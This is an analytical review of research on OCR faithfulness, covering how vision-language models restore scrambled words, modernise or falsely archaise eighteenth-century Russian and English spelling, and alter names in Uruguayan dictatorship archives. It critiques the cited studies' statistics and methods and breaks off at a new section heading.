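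The arithmetic supports this too. Tesseract's percentages exactly match 109, 17 and 15 errors out of 141. If those 141 errors are 0.69 per cent of the scrambled words, there were about 20,400 scrambled words, or 41 per page. The percentages for olmOCR fit a total of 991 errors, 581 of them rewrites. At that model's error rate of 4.81 per cent, this implies about 20,600 scrambled words. The two estimates nearly agree even though the systems made very different numbers of errors, and 41 per page is within the reported range.

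To estimate how often a model restored the original word, one multiplies the two figures:

share of scrambled words restored = error rate on scrambled words × share of those errors that are rewrites

For Qwen3.5-4B this is 3.00% × 27.35%, or about 0.8%. The table gives the same estimate for ten of the systems, along with their error rates on unaltered words.

| System | Type | Errors on scrambled words | Rewrites as share of those errors | Scrambled words restored (estimate) | Errors on original pages | Errors on untouched words of scrambled pages |
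|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | traditional | 0.69% | 0% | 0% | 0.40% | 0.57% |
| docTR | traditional | 0.80% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% | 0.68% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | specialised | 1.15% | 16% | 0.2% | 0.37% | 0.93% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | specialised | 1.96% | 54% | 1.1% | 0.36% | 1.66% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | specialised | 4.81% | 59% | 2.8% | 0.42% | 3.76% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | general | 0.60% | 0% | 0% | 0.35% | 0.41% |
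| Qwen3.5-4B | general | 3.00% | 27% | 0.8% | 0.35% | 2.18% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | general | 3.37% | 24% | 0.8% | 0.73% | 2.45% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | general | 3.95% | 31% | 1.2% | 0.40% | 2.93% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | general | 10.40% | 46% | 4.8% | 1.34% | 7.89% |

The worst model here, InternVL3.5-4B, restored roughly one scrambled word in 20, and Qwen3.5-4B restored about one in 120. These rates are far below 27 or 59 per cent, but still well above traditional OCR's rate of zero.

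The estimates count only exact restorations, so they probably understate silent correction somewhat. A near miss may be a partial repair, and a model can also replace a scrambled word with a different real one. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, planted errors in pages given to the specialised model DeepSeek-OCR. The model restored "ayreadl" to "already", but changed "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", to "expected". The total error rate on scrambled words, 3 per cent for Qwen3.5-4B, is an upper limit on the rate of silent correction.

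### Subtler misspellings

Other researchers have planted errors that are much harder for models to copy. CHAOS-Bench, introduced in *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), uses images of academic papers. According to *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026), the test changes one character in two or three words on each page and measures how many of the altered words the model reproduces. HunyuanOCR-1.5 did best among the models its developers compared, but it reproduced only about 14 per cent of the altered words.

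The same model can appear much more faithful on some pages than on others. *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-2B, a smaller relative of the model in FaithC4, on CHAOS-Bench and on GlitchText, a set of familiar passages with errors, shown on a plain background. The model kept 4 per cent of the altered words on CHAOS-Bench. On GlitchText it correctly reproduced about 76 per cent of the anomalies and corrected 15 per cent.

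The size of the misspelling probably explains part of the gap. By Bayes' rule, the image of a word with one wrong letter fits the correct word almost as well as the misspelling, so even a moderate prior for the correct word can lead the model to output it. The image of a thoroughly scrambled word fits the correct word much less well. Academic pages are also dense, and a model that fails to see a small letter is scored as if it had seen the letter and overridden it. But illegible type can't be the full explanation, because Qwen3.5-2B kept 60 per cent of the altered words on the same pages after Wang and colleagues trained it to copy misspellings.

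FaithC4's low restoration rates therefore apply to heavy misspellings on simple pages. Real misprints, such as "theme" for "them", usually involve a letter or two.

### Errors on words nobody altered

The planted misspellings also made the models worse at copying the rest of the page. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.40 per cent of the words wrong on original pages and 2.93 per cent of the untouched words wrong on scrambled pages, a rate 7.3 times as high. Lee and colleagues give this as the largest increase. It is the largest among the general-purpose models, but the rate for olmOCR-2-7B rose about ninefold, from 0.42 to 3.76 per cent. The rates for the two traditional programs rose by a factor of 1.2 to 2.7, depending on the alteration.

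A scrambled English page has about 560 untouched words and 41 scrambled ones. At the rates above, Qwen3-VL-4B made about 16 errors in the untouched words and one or two in the scrambled ones, compared with two or three on the whole original page. Most of the 6.9-point increase in word error rate therefore comes from words that the researchers had left alone, and only a small part from misspellings that the model silently corrected.

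Lee and colleagues think the two kinds of error share a mechanism, because models that rewrite more also tend to make more errors elsewhere. Gemini-3-Flash, which restored no scrambled words, had an increase of only 1.2 times in errors elsewhere. This is suggestive, but the averages could also reflect a few pages where a model skipped or repeated a line, which makes dozens of untouched words count as errors at once. The researchers excluded outputs that had failed completely, such as refusals and endless repetition, but this would not exclude a page with a skipped line.

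A model's accuracy on clean text does not reveal the problem. Qwen3.5-4B and Gemini-3-Flash both got 0.35 per cent of words wrong on original pages, but on scrambled pages Qwen3.5-4B made more than five times as many errors in the untouched words.

### Larger models

To test whether larger models do better, Lee and colleagues separately compared two families of models on the English pages. The baselines differ slightly from those of the main experiment, so the two sets of numbers should not be mixed. The results below are averaged over the three kinds of alteration.

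| Model | Word error rate on original pages | Average added error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.39% | 1.63 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.42% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.25% | 1.28 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.14% | 1.30 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.17% | 1.19 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.58% | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.29% | 1.93 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.17% | 1.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.21% | 1.38 |

The paper describes a dip at two billion parameters, a peak at four billion and a plateau after that. Qwen3-VL fits this pattern, but Qwen3.5 doesn't really, since its smallest model did worst and its 9B model did marginally worse than its 4B. In both families, the larger models read clean pages better than the smallest ones, but beyond two billion parameters their extra errors on altered pages didn't fall correspondingly.

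Larger models may even be more prone to silent correction when they fail. In the earlier version of the study, Lee and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL-4B with a version of 235 billion parameters on scrambled research papers. The larger model lost less accuracy overall, but 69 per cent of its errors on scrambled words restored the original, against 54 per cent for the smaller one. Similarly, on the scene images of Cheng and colleagues, the standard versions of Qwen3-VL returned the conventional spelling for 19 per cent of signs at 8B, 28 per cent at 32B and 32 per cent at 235B. All three copied about 61 or 62 per cent of signs correctly, so the larger models made fewer of the odd errors that a reader would notice.

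### Inside Qwen3-VL-4B

Lee and colleagues also looked at what happens inside one model while it reads an altered word. They highlighted one word in yellow on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B, "What is the highlighted word in this document?" They repeated the question with the word scrambled, with look-alike letters and with random letters.

Qwen3-VL-4B processes its input in 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, or vector, for every token. The layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, including the patches of the image, and a feed-forward network (FFN) then transforms each token's vector separately. The researchers recorded the FFN's output at the last token of the input, just before the model begins its answer, and compared the vector for the altered page (a) with the vector for the original page (b)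 by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Up to layer 12, the similarity stayed above 0.999 for all three alterations. It then fell, averaging 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for look-alikes and 0.32 for random letters at layer 35.

The model answered with the original word for 4.9 per cent of the scrambled words, 6.0 per cent of the look-alikes and none of the random strings. It copied the altered word exactly in 69, 63 and 76 per cent of cases respectively. When transcribing whole pages, it got about 96 per cent of scrambled words right, so answering the question is evidently a different and harder task. The question may also invite correction, since someone who asks what a word is might want the intended word rather than the letters printed.

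To link the vectors with the answers, the researchers sorted the scrambled words into quarters by their similarity at layer 35. The two lowest quarters had no rewrites, the third had one, and the highest had 19. The paper gives the rate in the highest quarter as 4.66 per cent, but this seems to be 19 divided by all of the roughly 409 scrambled words. A quarter has about 102 words, so the rate within it is about 19 per cent, which makes the association considerably stronger.

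Lee and colleagues conclude that rewriting is "gated by" similarity, meaning that if a misspelling barely changes the model's internal representation, the language prior can pull the answer back to the familiar word. Similarity and rewriting are associated, but this doesn't show that similarity controls rewriting. At the last layer, the model is about to produce the first token of its answer, so if it is going to answer "problem" on both the original and the altered page, the two vectors will tend to be alike. High similarity there could be a result of the model being about to give the original word. The look-alike words also don't fit the conclusion well, because their average similarity was lower than that of scrambled words but the model restored more of them.

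The paper also argues that the model detects the misspelling and rewrites it anyway. In layer 4, for example, attention to the highlighted word was 2.14 times as strong when the word was scrambled as when it was intact. But that figure is an average over all the scrambled words, and the model restored only one in 20 of them. The quarter of words rewritten most often received slightly less attention than the rest. The extra attention may have gone mainly to words that the model copied correctly, so it is unclear whether the model registers a misspelling before restoring the word.

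For about 4 per cent of the altered words, the model answered with a prominent word from elsewhere on the page instead of the printed word or the original. Asked about "Leonardo" in an article on disruptive innovation, it answered "innovation" under all three alterations. Lee and colleagues attribute such answers to severe disruption of the word. But the model also gave wrong words for 2.8 per cent of the *unaltered* targets, so in many cases it may have failed to find the highlight.

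The model restored 18 of the 208 scrambled words with four to six letters, two of the 63 with seven letters, and none of the 138 with eight or more. The paper calls this a step with "a clean cutoff between 7 and 8 characters". The decline with length is well supported, but the cutoff isn't. If all words of seven or more letters had the same small chance of being restored, both restored words would have seven letters about one time in ten. The true rate for words of eight or more letters could still be as high as about 2 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval), so it would be unwise to assume that the model never restores them.

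### Asking for an exact copy

A simple remedy is to tell the model not to correct anything. Lee and colleagues tried this on two models, adding to the prompt that the document might contain typos or scrambled words and that the model should transcribe everything exactly as it appeared. They again used separate baselines from the main experiment.

| Model and prompt | Original pages | Added by scrambling | Added by look-alikes | Added by random letters |
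|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, ordinary prompt | 0.29% | 2.04 | 2.05 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no-correction prompt | 0.66% | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, ordinary prompt | 0.25% | 1.48 | 1.63 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no-correction prompt | 0.34% | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

The instruction cut the added error by 30 to 50 per cent. Part of this reduction is an artefact, because added error is measured relative to the error on the original pages, which went up. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the total word error rate on scrambled pages fell by about a quarter, from 2.33 to 1.73 per cent. On pages with random letters it fell only from 1.98 to 1.79 per cent.

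It is also uncertain whether the no-correction prompt reduces accuracy on clean text. The researchers ran the prompt a second time with the models' reasoning mode switched on, which lets a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Neither model wrote any substantial reasoning, so the two runs should have given similar results. Yet Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on original pages was 0.66 per cent in one run and 0.29 per cent in the other. Differences of a few tenths of a point may therefore be little more than noise, and the prompt may not reduce accuracy on clean text at all.

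Models that do reason at length can transcribe less faithfully. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B returned the conventional spelling for 38 per cent of signs, twice the rate of the standard version. For a sign that read "uher", the standard version answered "uher". The reasoning version reproduced those letters in its written reasoning, but then flagged them as doubtful and answered "usher".

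### Product codes in real documents

FaithC4's pages are artificial, so Lee and colleagues also ran a test on 150 real PDF documents about product compliance. The task was to find the ASINs, Amazon's ten-character product codes, such as B0CNSR37BD. Like a word of random letters, an ASIN has no meaning or expected spelling. Getting one character wrong can turn it into the code for a different product, or for none.

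The researchers compared two ways of extracting the codes. In the first, a VLM listed the codes directly from the page images. In the second, an OCR system transcribed the pages, and then a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picked the codes out of the text. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of listed codes that are correct with the share of actual codes that the system found.

The median score was 93.5 per cent for the two-step arrangement and 68.6 per cent for the direct one. Qwen3-VL-4B came last, with 35 per cent. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence for separating reading from understanding. But the direct models, all small, had to find the codes as well as read them, while the two-step systems used Claude, a much more capable model, to find them. A fairer test would have had the small models transcribe the pages and then given their text to Claude too.

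The results don't favour traditional OCR over VLMs either. The two best scores, 99.1 and 98.4 per cent, came from pipelines built on the specialised VLMs MinerU2.5-Pro and LightOnOCR-2-1B. The traditional engines docTR and Tesseract scored 96.1 and 86.4. Even olmOCR-2-7B, which restored more scrambled words than any other specialised model, scored 93.5.

The FaithC4 scores predicted the product-code results fairly well. Across the 12 systems in both tests, those with more added error on pages with random letters tended to do worse on the codes (a rank correlation of −0.76, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders). Qwen3-VL-4B was the clear exception, with a middling result on random letters and the worst on codes. For anyone who needs exact identifiers, a test on planted random strings is more informative than a score on clean prose, but it can't replace checking the codes themselves.

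## Eighteenth-century books in Russian and English: modern spelling and false archaism

Unlike the misspellings planted on FaithC4 pages, "antient" was an ordinary spelling of "ancient" in eighteenth-century English books. A model that modernises it removes evidence of how people wrote. A model can also make the opposite error by inserting letters that were already obsolete when the book was published.

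Maria Levchenko of the University of Bologna documented both modernized spelling and false archaism in transcriptions of eighteenth-century Russian books, in *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) and *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs* (2025). A Finnish group has since studied eighteenth-century English books, using models it had trained to keep the old spelling.

### Two Russian spelling reforms

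A faithful copy of a Russian book from 1780 has to keep letters that modern Russian lacks, without bringing back the ones that Peter the Great's reform removed. Between 1708 and 1710 Peter introduced a simpler typeface for secular books, the Civil font. It reduced the roughly 45 letters of the Church Slavonic script to 38, and by the middle of the century printers using it had given up medieval letters such as ѧ (little yus) and ѡ (omega). In 1918 the Bolsheviks abolished four more letters, ѣ, ѳ, і and ѵ, along with the hard sign ъ at the end of words, so дѣло ("matter") became дело and миръ ("peace") became мир. Soviet publishers then reissued older literature in the new spelling, and the Russian National Corpus, a large reference collection, normalises historical texts in the same way.

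The letter ї doesn't belong clearly before or after these dates, because printers gradually replaced it with і during the eighteenth century. In Levchenko's material it occurs about eight times a page in books from the 1750s to the 1770s and becomes rarer after that.

### A thousand pages of Russian print

A model may do well on a famous book because the text was in its training data. To avoid this, Levchenko took scans from a restricted collection of the National Library of Russia, chose books that nobody had transcribed online, and kept her transcriptions offline while developers were training the models. The set has about 1,030 pages from 428 books published between 1752 and 1801. According to her project page, *Historical OCR Analysis*, it contains 933,000 characters, or about 900 a page.

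To make the reference text, Levchenko trained TrOCR, a neural network built only for OCR, on some of these pages and used it to draft the rest. One expert then corrected every line, keeping the old spelling, the line breaks and the misprints. A second person checked 500 lines and agreed with 99.93 per cent of the characters, so probably few machine errors remain from the draft.

Levchenko tested 12 models: Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, four versions of Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and Llama 4 Maverick and Scout. All are now superseded. By June 2026, *MUDIDI* (2026), a project on digitising multilingual dictionaries, was using GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Levchenko's figures describe the models of 2024 and early 2025, so a library choosing a system today shouldn't rely on her rankings.

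Each model transcribed the pages in three modes: one line at a time, a sliding window of three lines in which it transcribed only the middle one, and the whole page at once. Full pages gave the lowest character error rate (CER) for seven of the 11 models with published results. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a CER of 3.36 per cent on full pages, 7.83 with the sliding window and 9.35 on single lines. Both Claude models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout did best on single lines. More context evidently helps many models read, but it could also strengthen their bias towards expected spellings. Levchenko doesn't report how often old letters survived in each mode, so we can't tell from her results whether this happened.

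The best result for any general model, 3.36 per cent, was far better than those of three existing OCR systems on a sample of 100 pages: 21.55 per cent for Tesseract, 26.93 for a model trained on eighteenth-century Russian print for the Transkribus platform, and 45.96 for Surya, an open-source toolkit. The TrOCR model trained on pages from the collection did better still, with 1.83 per cent on pages held back from its training. That figure needs some caution, because Levchenko also reports that this model copied 99.84 per cent of lines perfectly, which is hard to reconcile with a word error rate of 7.82 per cent.

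### Measuring old letters separately

A character error rate reveals little about a rare letter such as ї. If a model lost all eight on an average page of 900 characters, its CER would rise by only about 0.9 percentage points. Levchenko therefore proposed two further measures, which she defines in words. The Historical Character Preservation Rate (HCPR) covers letters that belong to the period but not to modern spelling, or that were used differently then: і or ї, ѣ and ъ. The Archaic Insertion Rate (AIR) covers letters that had gone out of use before the book was printed. As formulas, they amount to:

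HCPR = period letters in the reference that the output keeps / all period letters in the reference

AIR = obsolete letters that the output adds / number of pages

One of her examples shows why both are necessary. A book has the phrase двухъ лѣтахъ, десяти мѣсяцахъ ("two years, ten months"), with five period letters. GPT-4o kept all five, for an HCPR of 100 per cent, but replaced the я in десяти with an obsolete letter, an error that a reader checking only the ѣ's and ъ's would miss.

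The table gives full-page results for the seven models with an average for archaic insertions. The third column is the error rate on period letters, which is roughly 100 per cent minus HCPR.

| Model | CER | Errors on period letters | Archaic insertions per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.36% | 9.83% | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.94% | 12.86% | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.81% | 16.40% | 0.03 |
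| Claude 3.5 | 6.79% | 15.24% | 0.02 |
| o4-mini | 6.87% | 18.38% | 0.40 |
| Claude 3.7 | 7.32% | 15.29% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.90% | 16.94% | 0.32 |

Every model made at least twice as many errors on period letters as expected from its overall CER. CER is also a poor guide to false archaism. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked second for accuracy but worst for archaic insertions.

### Which letters survived

The models kept most of the more common old letters. Gemini 2.5 Pro preserved 93.1 per cent of the hard signs and 91.7 per cent of the ѣ's. OpenAI's models replaced ѣ with modern е more often than the other families did, but only 2.3 to 6.1 per cent of the time.

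The models preserved the letter ї much less often, from 2.1 per cent of cases in Qwen2.5-VL and o4-mini to 30.3 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They replaced it with і in 60 to 84 per cent of all cases. Levchenko calls this the most revealing part of her results. She argues that because the models wrote a similar letter in the right place, they must have seen ї and "corrected" it.

This doesn't follow, because the two letters differ by a single dot, and a model that missed the dot would also write і in the right place. In *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, Levchenko herself lists this pair among the easily confused letters of the Civil font. The high rate could result from poor vision, an expectation of і, or both, since one small dot in an old scan is weak evidence against even a moderate preference for і.

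Other losses were clearly visual. In eighteenth-century print, ѣ and ъ often stand slightly higher than their neighbours, and the Claude models sometimes read them as capitals. They preserved 68 to 73 per cent of the hard signs and capitalised another 16.5 to 18.4 per cent, so more than half of their failures on this letter were unrelated to modern spelling. HCPR still counts these as lost letters, so a low score is poor evidence of modernisation unless someone has checked what the model wrote instead.

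The letter т could look almost the same as ш in this typeface, and many models confused them. In one passage соединиться ("to combine") became соединишься ("you will combine"), which is a real Russian word, although the mistake probably came from the shape of the letter. Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 4 Maverick more often wrote п for т. In 19.5 per cent of cases, GPT-4.1 replaced ї with a Latin i, which looks right on the screen but makes the word impossible to find in a Cyrillic search.

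Levchenko calls such patterns the "signatures" of model families. Some do seem to be shared within a family, such as Claude's capitals. But Gemini 2.5 Flash inserted about 50 times as many archaic letters as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so knowing who made a model is not enough to predict its errors.

### Letters from the wrong century

Levchenko had expected the models to modernise spelling and was surprised to find archaic letters. GPT-4o put them into 59 per cent of its files, in positions where Church Slavonic texts have them. Little yus usually replaced я in reflexive verb endings and after soft consonants, and omega appeared in prepositions and prefixes. Gemini 2.5 Flash also added medieval accents and breathing marks. The models used forms that looked suitably old, as the Domesday scribes did when they wrote *æ* where Latin had a plain *e*.

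A model could modernise a word and add false archaisms to it at the same time. One book has Ишпанїю, an old form of "Spain". GPT-4.1 replaced шп with сп, as in modern Russian, but it also changed the first letter to і, which Russian abolished in 1918, and ended the word with an obsolete letter. The result begins with Іспан-, which is also the modern Ukrainian spelling. Levchenko found Serbian and Ukrainian letters in Gemini's output too, so some of the apparent archaisms may come from other living languages.

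She thinks the models have learned various historical forms of Russian without learning when each was in use, and so lump them together as "old". The examples support this up to a point. GPT-4o replaced the я in десяти but left the one in the next word, which nobody following medieval rules would do. She makes the stronger claim that models cannot learn to keep the periods apart unless developers label the training texts by date, but her own table is evidence against this. Claude 3.7 inserted no archaic letters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted one on about every fiftieth page. These two models may simply not write such letters, whatever the period of the text. To find out, someone would have to give them a medieval text and see whether they keep its yuses and omegas.

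The count of insertions also has a weakness, because it includes ѵ as a letter that Peter's reform eliminated. Elsewhere the same paper lists ѵ among the letters abolished in 1918, and Levchenko's longer prompts include it among those to preserve, so an added ѵ, though still an error, is not always an anachronism.

The wording of her prompts may be a simpler explanation for some of the false archaisms. She asked the models in every English prompt to "preserve the original Old Russian orthography". "Old Russian" is also the usual name for the language of medieval manuscripts, in which ѧ and ѡ are correct. She tested no prompt without such a phrase, so her tests cannot rule this explanation out.

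### Prompts and second passes

The main tests used short prompts. Levchenko compared these, on the best models, with two longer prompts, one in English and one in Russian, that gave the book's title, year and place of publication and listed the old letters to preserve. The Russian prompt also explained that the book dated from between the two reforms and named letters it would not contain, including ѡ, ѧ and ѫ.

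With the Russian prompt, CER fell by up to two percentage points for models such as Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GPT-4.1 and o4-mini hardly changed. The longer English prompt sometimes made the results worse. The Russian prompt also contained information that the English one lacked, so these results don't show that a model should be prompted in the language of the book.

With the Russian prompt, models preserved significantly more of the legitimate old letters (p < 0.001). Archaic insertions fell from 0.23 to 0.13 a page, but the drop was not statistically significant. If the prompt had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in five (p = 0.200). It is therefore uncertain whether listing the forbidden letters helped. Most models inserted so few of them that a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

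Many digitisation projects add a post-correction step, in which a language model cleans up a transcription. In Levchenko's tests, a model given both the transcription and the page image did no better than when it read the page from scratch, and she suspects that it was in effect doing just that. When it received only the transcription, it consistently made the text worse. Without the image, a model has to rely on its expectations and can't check whether an odd form is a misreading or an eighteenth-century spelling.

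Others have had better results with English. *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (2025) reports that openly available language models show promise in reducing character errors in historical English texts. Levchenko also cites Mark Humphries and colleagues, who used post-correction to reduce error rates on eighteenth- and nineteenth-century English manuscripts from about 5 to 7 per cent to 1.8 per cent. The spelling in such manuscripts is much closer to modern English than Civil-font Russian is to modern Russian, so a correction toward the expected word will more often be right. A lower CER doesn't rule out silent correction, since a model can fix ten misreadings and still modernise one spelling.

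### English books and a model trained on old spelling

An obvious remedy for modernisation is to train a model on pages whose transcriptions keep the old forms. Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026), in *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, did this with a large version of TrOCR and with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose VLM. For Qwen, they adjusted a small set of parameters and left the vision encoder unchanged.

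Both models learned from about 195,000 images of single lines. People had corrected the transcriptions of some 62,000 of these by hand. Another 68,000 came from *Eighteenth Century Collections Online*, a large archive of scanned books, and a program had matched them to existing transcriptions. The remaining 65,000 were artificial lines in period typefaces on scanned paper. The transcriptions kept the original spelling, the long s (ſ) and ligatures such as æ. The researchers tested both models on about 10,000 lines from some 200 pages of books not used in training.

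| Test lines | Qwen CER | TrOCR CER | Qwen WER | TrOCR WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.60% | 1.05% | 2.48% | 3.89% |
| Colour scans | 0.50% | 0.82% | 2.25% | 3.40% |
| Black-and-white scans | 0.77% | 1.46% | 2.87% | 4.75% |

Qwen is clearly more accurate by these figures, especially on poor scans. Vesalainen and colleagues asked whether the two models' remaining errors were of the same kind, and proposed four hypotheses about how the models would differ.

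They expected TrOCR to stay closer to the shapes on the page, and report that it did. It more often confused letters that look alike, even when the result wasn't a word. For example, it turned "summoned" into "summened", while Qwen read the word correctly. A proofreader or spell-checker will catch "summened" at once.

They also expected Qwen to resolve doubtful places by writing a plausible word. The totals didn't bear this out, because a substantial share of both models' errors were real words. The support comes from individual cases:

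| Printed text | Output |
|---|---|
| rigorously enforced | merely enforced |
| Groans of the Britains | Gentleman of the Britains |
| Artay, commissions of | free commissions of |
| tarded not the execution | seemed not the execution |
| ward to assert | used to assert |

"Merely enforced" is grammatical and nearly reverses the sense. The "Groans of the Britains" are the Britons' last appeal to Rome for help, and a reader searching for that phrase won't find it where the transcription reads "Gentleman". No spell-checker would flag either change.

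The last two rows seem to result from how the researchers cut the pages into lines. "Tarded" is presumably the second half of "retarded", split across two lines, and "ward" the end of a word like "forward". The model saw only one line at a time, so it could not recover the first half. A person given the same line might copy the fragment, and the model should have done so too, but a system that reads whole pages would have this problem less often.

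TrOCR makes such substitutions too. Where one book has "his inequality to fulfil the conjugal duties", it wrote "his incapable to fulfil", replacing an unexpected word with one closer to the sense. Vesalainen and colleagues list this instead as an example of errors that spread, but it looks just as much like the effect of a language prior. Such an effect would be expected, since TrOCR also writes its output one token at a time and takes account of what it has already written.

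The third hypothesis, which directly concerned old spelling, received only qualified support. Leaving aside the long s, the two models normalised at similar overall rates but made different kinds of changes. TrOCR mostly split ligatures, writing "Caesar" for "Cæsar". Qwen did that too, but it also modernised the spelling of whole words, changing "Antient history" to "Ancient history" and "imploy their thoughts" to "employ their thoughts". A third example in this group, "phænomena" to "phaenomena", is another split ligature. The paper does not count the spelling changes separately, so it does not show how often Qwen makes them.

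The distinction matters a great deal for some purposes. If a model writes "ae" for "æ", an editor can restore most of the ligatures with a list of words, and a historian measuring how long "antient" remained in use is unaffected. But that historian's results would be wrong if the model had modernised even a small share of the "antients", particularly if it did so more often in badly printed books.

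The last hypothesis was that TrOCR would keep making errors once it lost its place in the text, while Qwen's errors would stay local. In one index entry, TrOCR turned "lords of, see Lords" into "jects of, see hards". Qwen's deviations were usually shorter, though not always less serious. It dropped the opening "Vespasian, i. 6." from another entry and left the rest of the line intact, so a reader would have no reason to suspect a gap.

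Vesalainen and colleagues attribute these contrasts to architecture, but the models differ in other ways. Qwen is far larger and had much broader earlier training. TrOCR also resizes every image to a fixed shape, which distorts long lines, and this alone could make it lose track of its position in the text. The paper twice states that TrOCR gets worse as lines get longer, but its table shows the word error rate falling from 15.28 per cent on short lines to 3.61 per cent on long ones.

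The researchers conclude that Qwen's lower error rate may outweigh its tendency to normalise, even for demanding editions, provided that editors watch for it. This is reasonable if someone will check the output against the scan. In a collection too large to check, TrOCR's more numerous errors may do less harm than Qwen's, at least where they produce obvious nonsense.

### Do modernised editions explain the changes?

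Levchenko traces modernisation to the training data. She argues that because publishers and corpora have put older Russian literature into post-1918 spelling, models have been trained on almost nothing else and treat the original forms as mistakes. She couldn't inspect the training data of commercial models and calls the causal link partly inferential, but her results allow some checks on it.

If models were imposing the spelling of modern editions, they should have replaced ѣ with е, replaced і with и, and dropped the final ъ. All three changes occurred, but the models kept most of the ѣ's and ъ's. They lost ї at by far the highest rate, usually replacing it with і, where modern editions use и. That change fits a missed dot, or the influence of nineteenth-century books in their original spelling, better than it fits the influence of post-1918 reprints.

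The false archaisms also show that the models were trained on more than modernised editions. A model can't put a little yus where Church Slavonic has one unless its training data included texts that use the letter.

A later study by Levchenko bears on the question more directly. Levchenko, in *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?* (2026), used 374 sentences from the same Russian collection, each paired with a version in modern spelling, and measured how well Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small text-only model, could predict them. The measure is perplexity. For a text of T tokens,

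PPL = P(text)^(−1/T)

A perplexity of 40 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. The old Russian spelling was only 1.25 times as surprising to the model as the modern one, compared with 2.42 times for seventeenth-century Italian. When she added a short note before each sentence giving its language and period, the perplexity of the old Russian fell by 17 per cent, to below that of the modern versions.

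The similar perplexities are weaker evidence against her explanation than they first appear. A model that had hardly ever seen the old spelling should predict it poorly, but perplexity is an average per token, and the old spelling breaks into more tokens (7,892 against 6,311 for the whole set). A transcriber has to choose between two complete readings, so the relevant quantity is the probability of the whole sentence, PPL^(−T), where T is the number of tokens. The average old sentence has 21.1 tokens at a perplexity of 38.2, and the average modern one has 16.9 at 36.7. On those figures, the old version is about ten million times less probable than the modern one, or nearly 200,000 times less probable when the note about the period is included.

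This estimate is rough because it multiplies averages and comes from a model other than those that read the page images, but it suggests how a strong overall preference for modern spelling can coexist with fairly faithful copying. If a sentence has eight old letters, a factor of ten million works out at about 7 or 8 per letter. A clearly printed ѣ looks so unlike е that the image should easily outweigh a preference of that size, but the second dot of an ї might not.

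This evidence doesn't show whether the preference for modern spelling comes from modernised editions or simply from the quantity of modern writing. Most text on the internet is recent, so "ancient" would be far more common than "antient" in a model's training data even if every eighteenth-century book online kept its original spelling. The English results fit either explanation. They do suggest that the preference is hard to remove, since Qwen still modernised some words after training on 195,000 lines that kept the old forms. Vesalainen and colleagues didn't report how Qwen performed without that training, so it is unknown how much it helped.

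A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same material, except that one gets old books in their original spelling and the other gets them in modernised editions. If both copies then modernised the spelling of unseen pages equally often, the modernised editions would be an unlikely cause.

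## The archive of the Uruguayan dictatorship: changed names and invented text

Models transcribing records of the military dictatorship that ruled Uruguay from 1973 to 1985 have replaced one person's name with another's and added text that isn't on the page. These errors change a record's content, unlike the change from "antient" to "ancient", which affects only spelling. Families, historians and courts use these records to find out what happened to people who disappeared.

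The Berrutti Archive consists mainly of typewritten reports by government agencies, preserved on microfilm. It is named after Azucena Berrutti, the defence minister who found the films in 2006, according to *Improving OCR using internal document redundancy* (Belzarena, Mowlavi and colleagues, 2025). *Continuidad de viejas prácticas* (2021), a study of military spying after the return of democracy, dates the discovery to 2007. It describes two cabinets at the Army Intelligence School that held about 1,500 rolls of film and more than three million documents. According to a 2019 rwr.fm interview, *Relatives of people disappeared by the dictatorship in Uruguay launch software*, the films include over 400,000 records of people whom intelligence agents followed, in a country of about three million people.

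The government counts 197 people who disappeared after their detention between 1968 and 1985. MercoPress' *Uruguay deepens its search for the dictatorship's disappeared* (2026) reports that many of the case files contain "very minimal information", so investigators look in the state archives for traces of a person's political activity or movements. A single page with the right name on it can matter a great deal to that search.

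The archive has three million pages, too many for anyone to read. Approved users consult the scans at the Luisa Cuesta Repository in Montevideo, where a program called LUZ finds pages that contain a given term, as Lima-Paysal and Hernández-Muñiz explain in *Archival Science, Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). NuestramemorIA's *Memories of the South* (2026) describes a newer project that will cross-reference scattered records to help find missing people. If a transcription replaces one name with another, a search for the first person misses the page, and the second person becomes linked to events they may have had nothing to do with.

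### Seventeen systems on 175 pages

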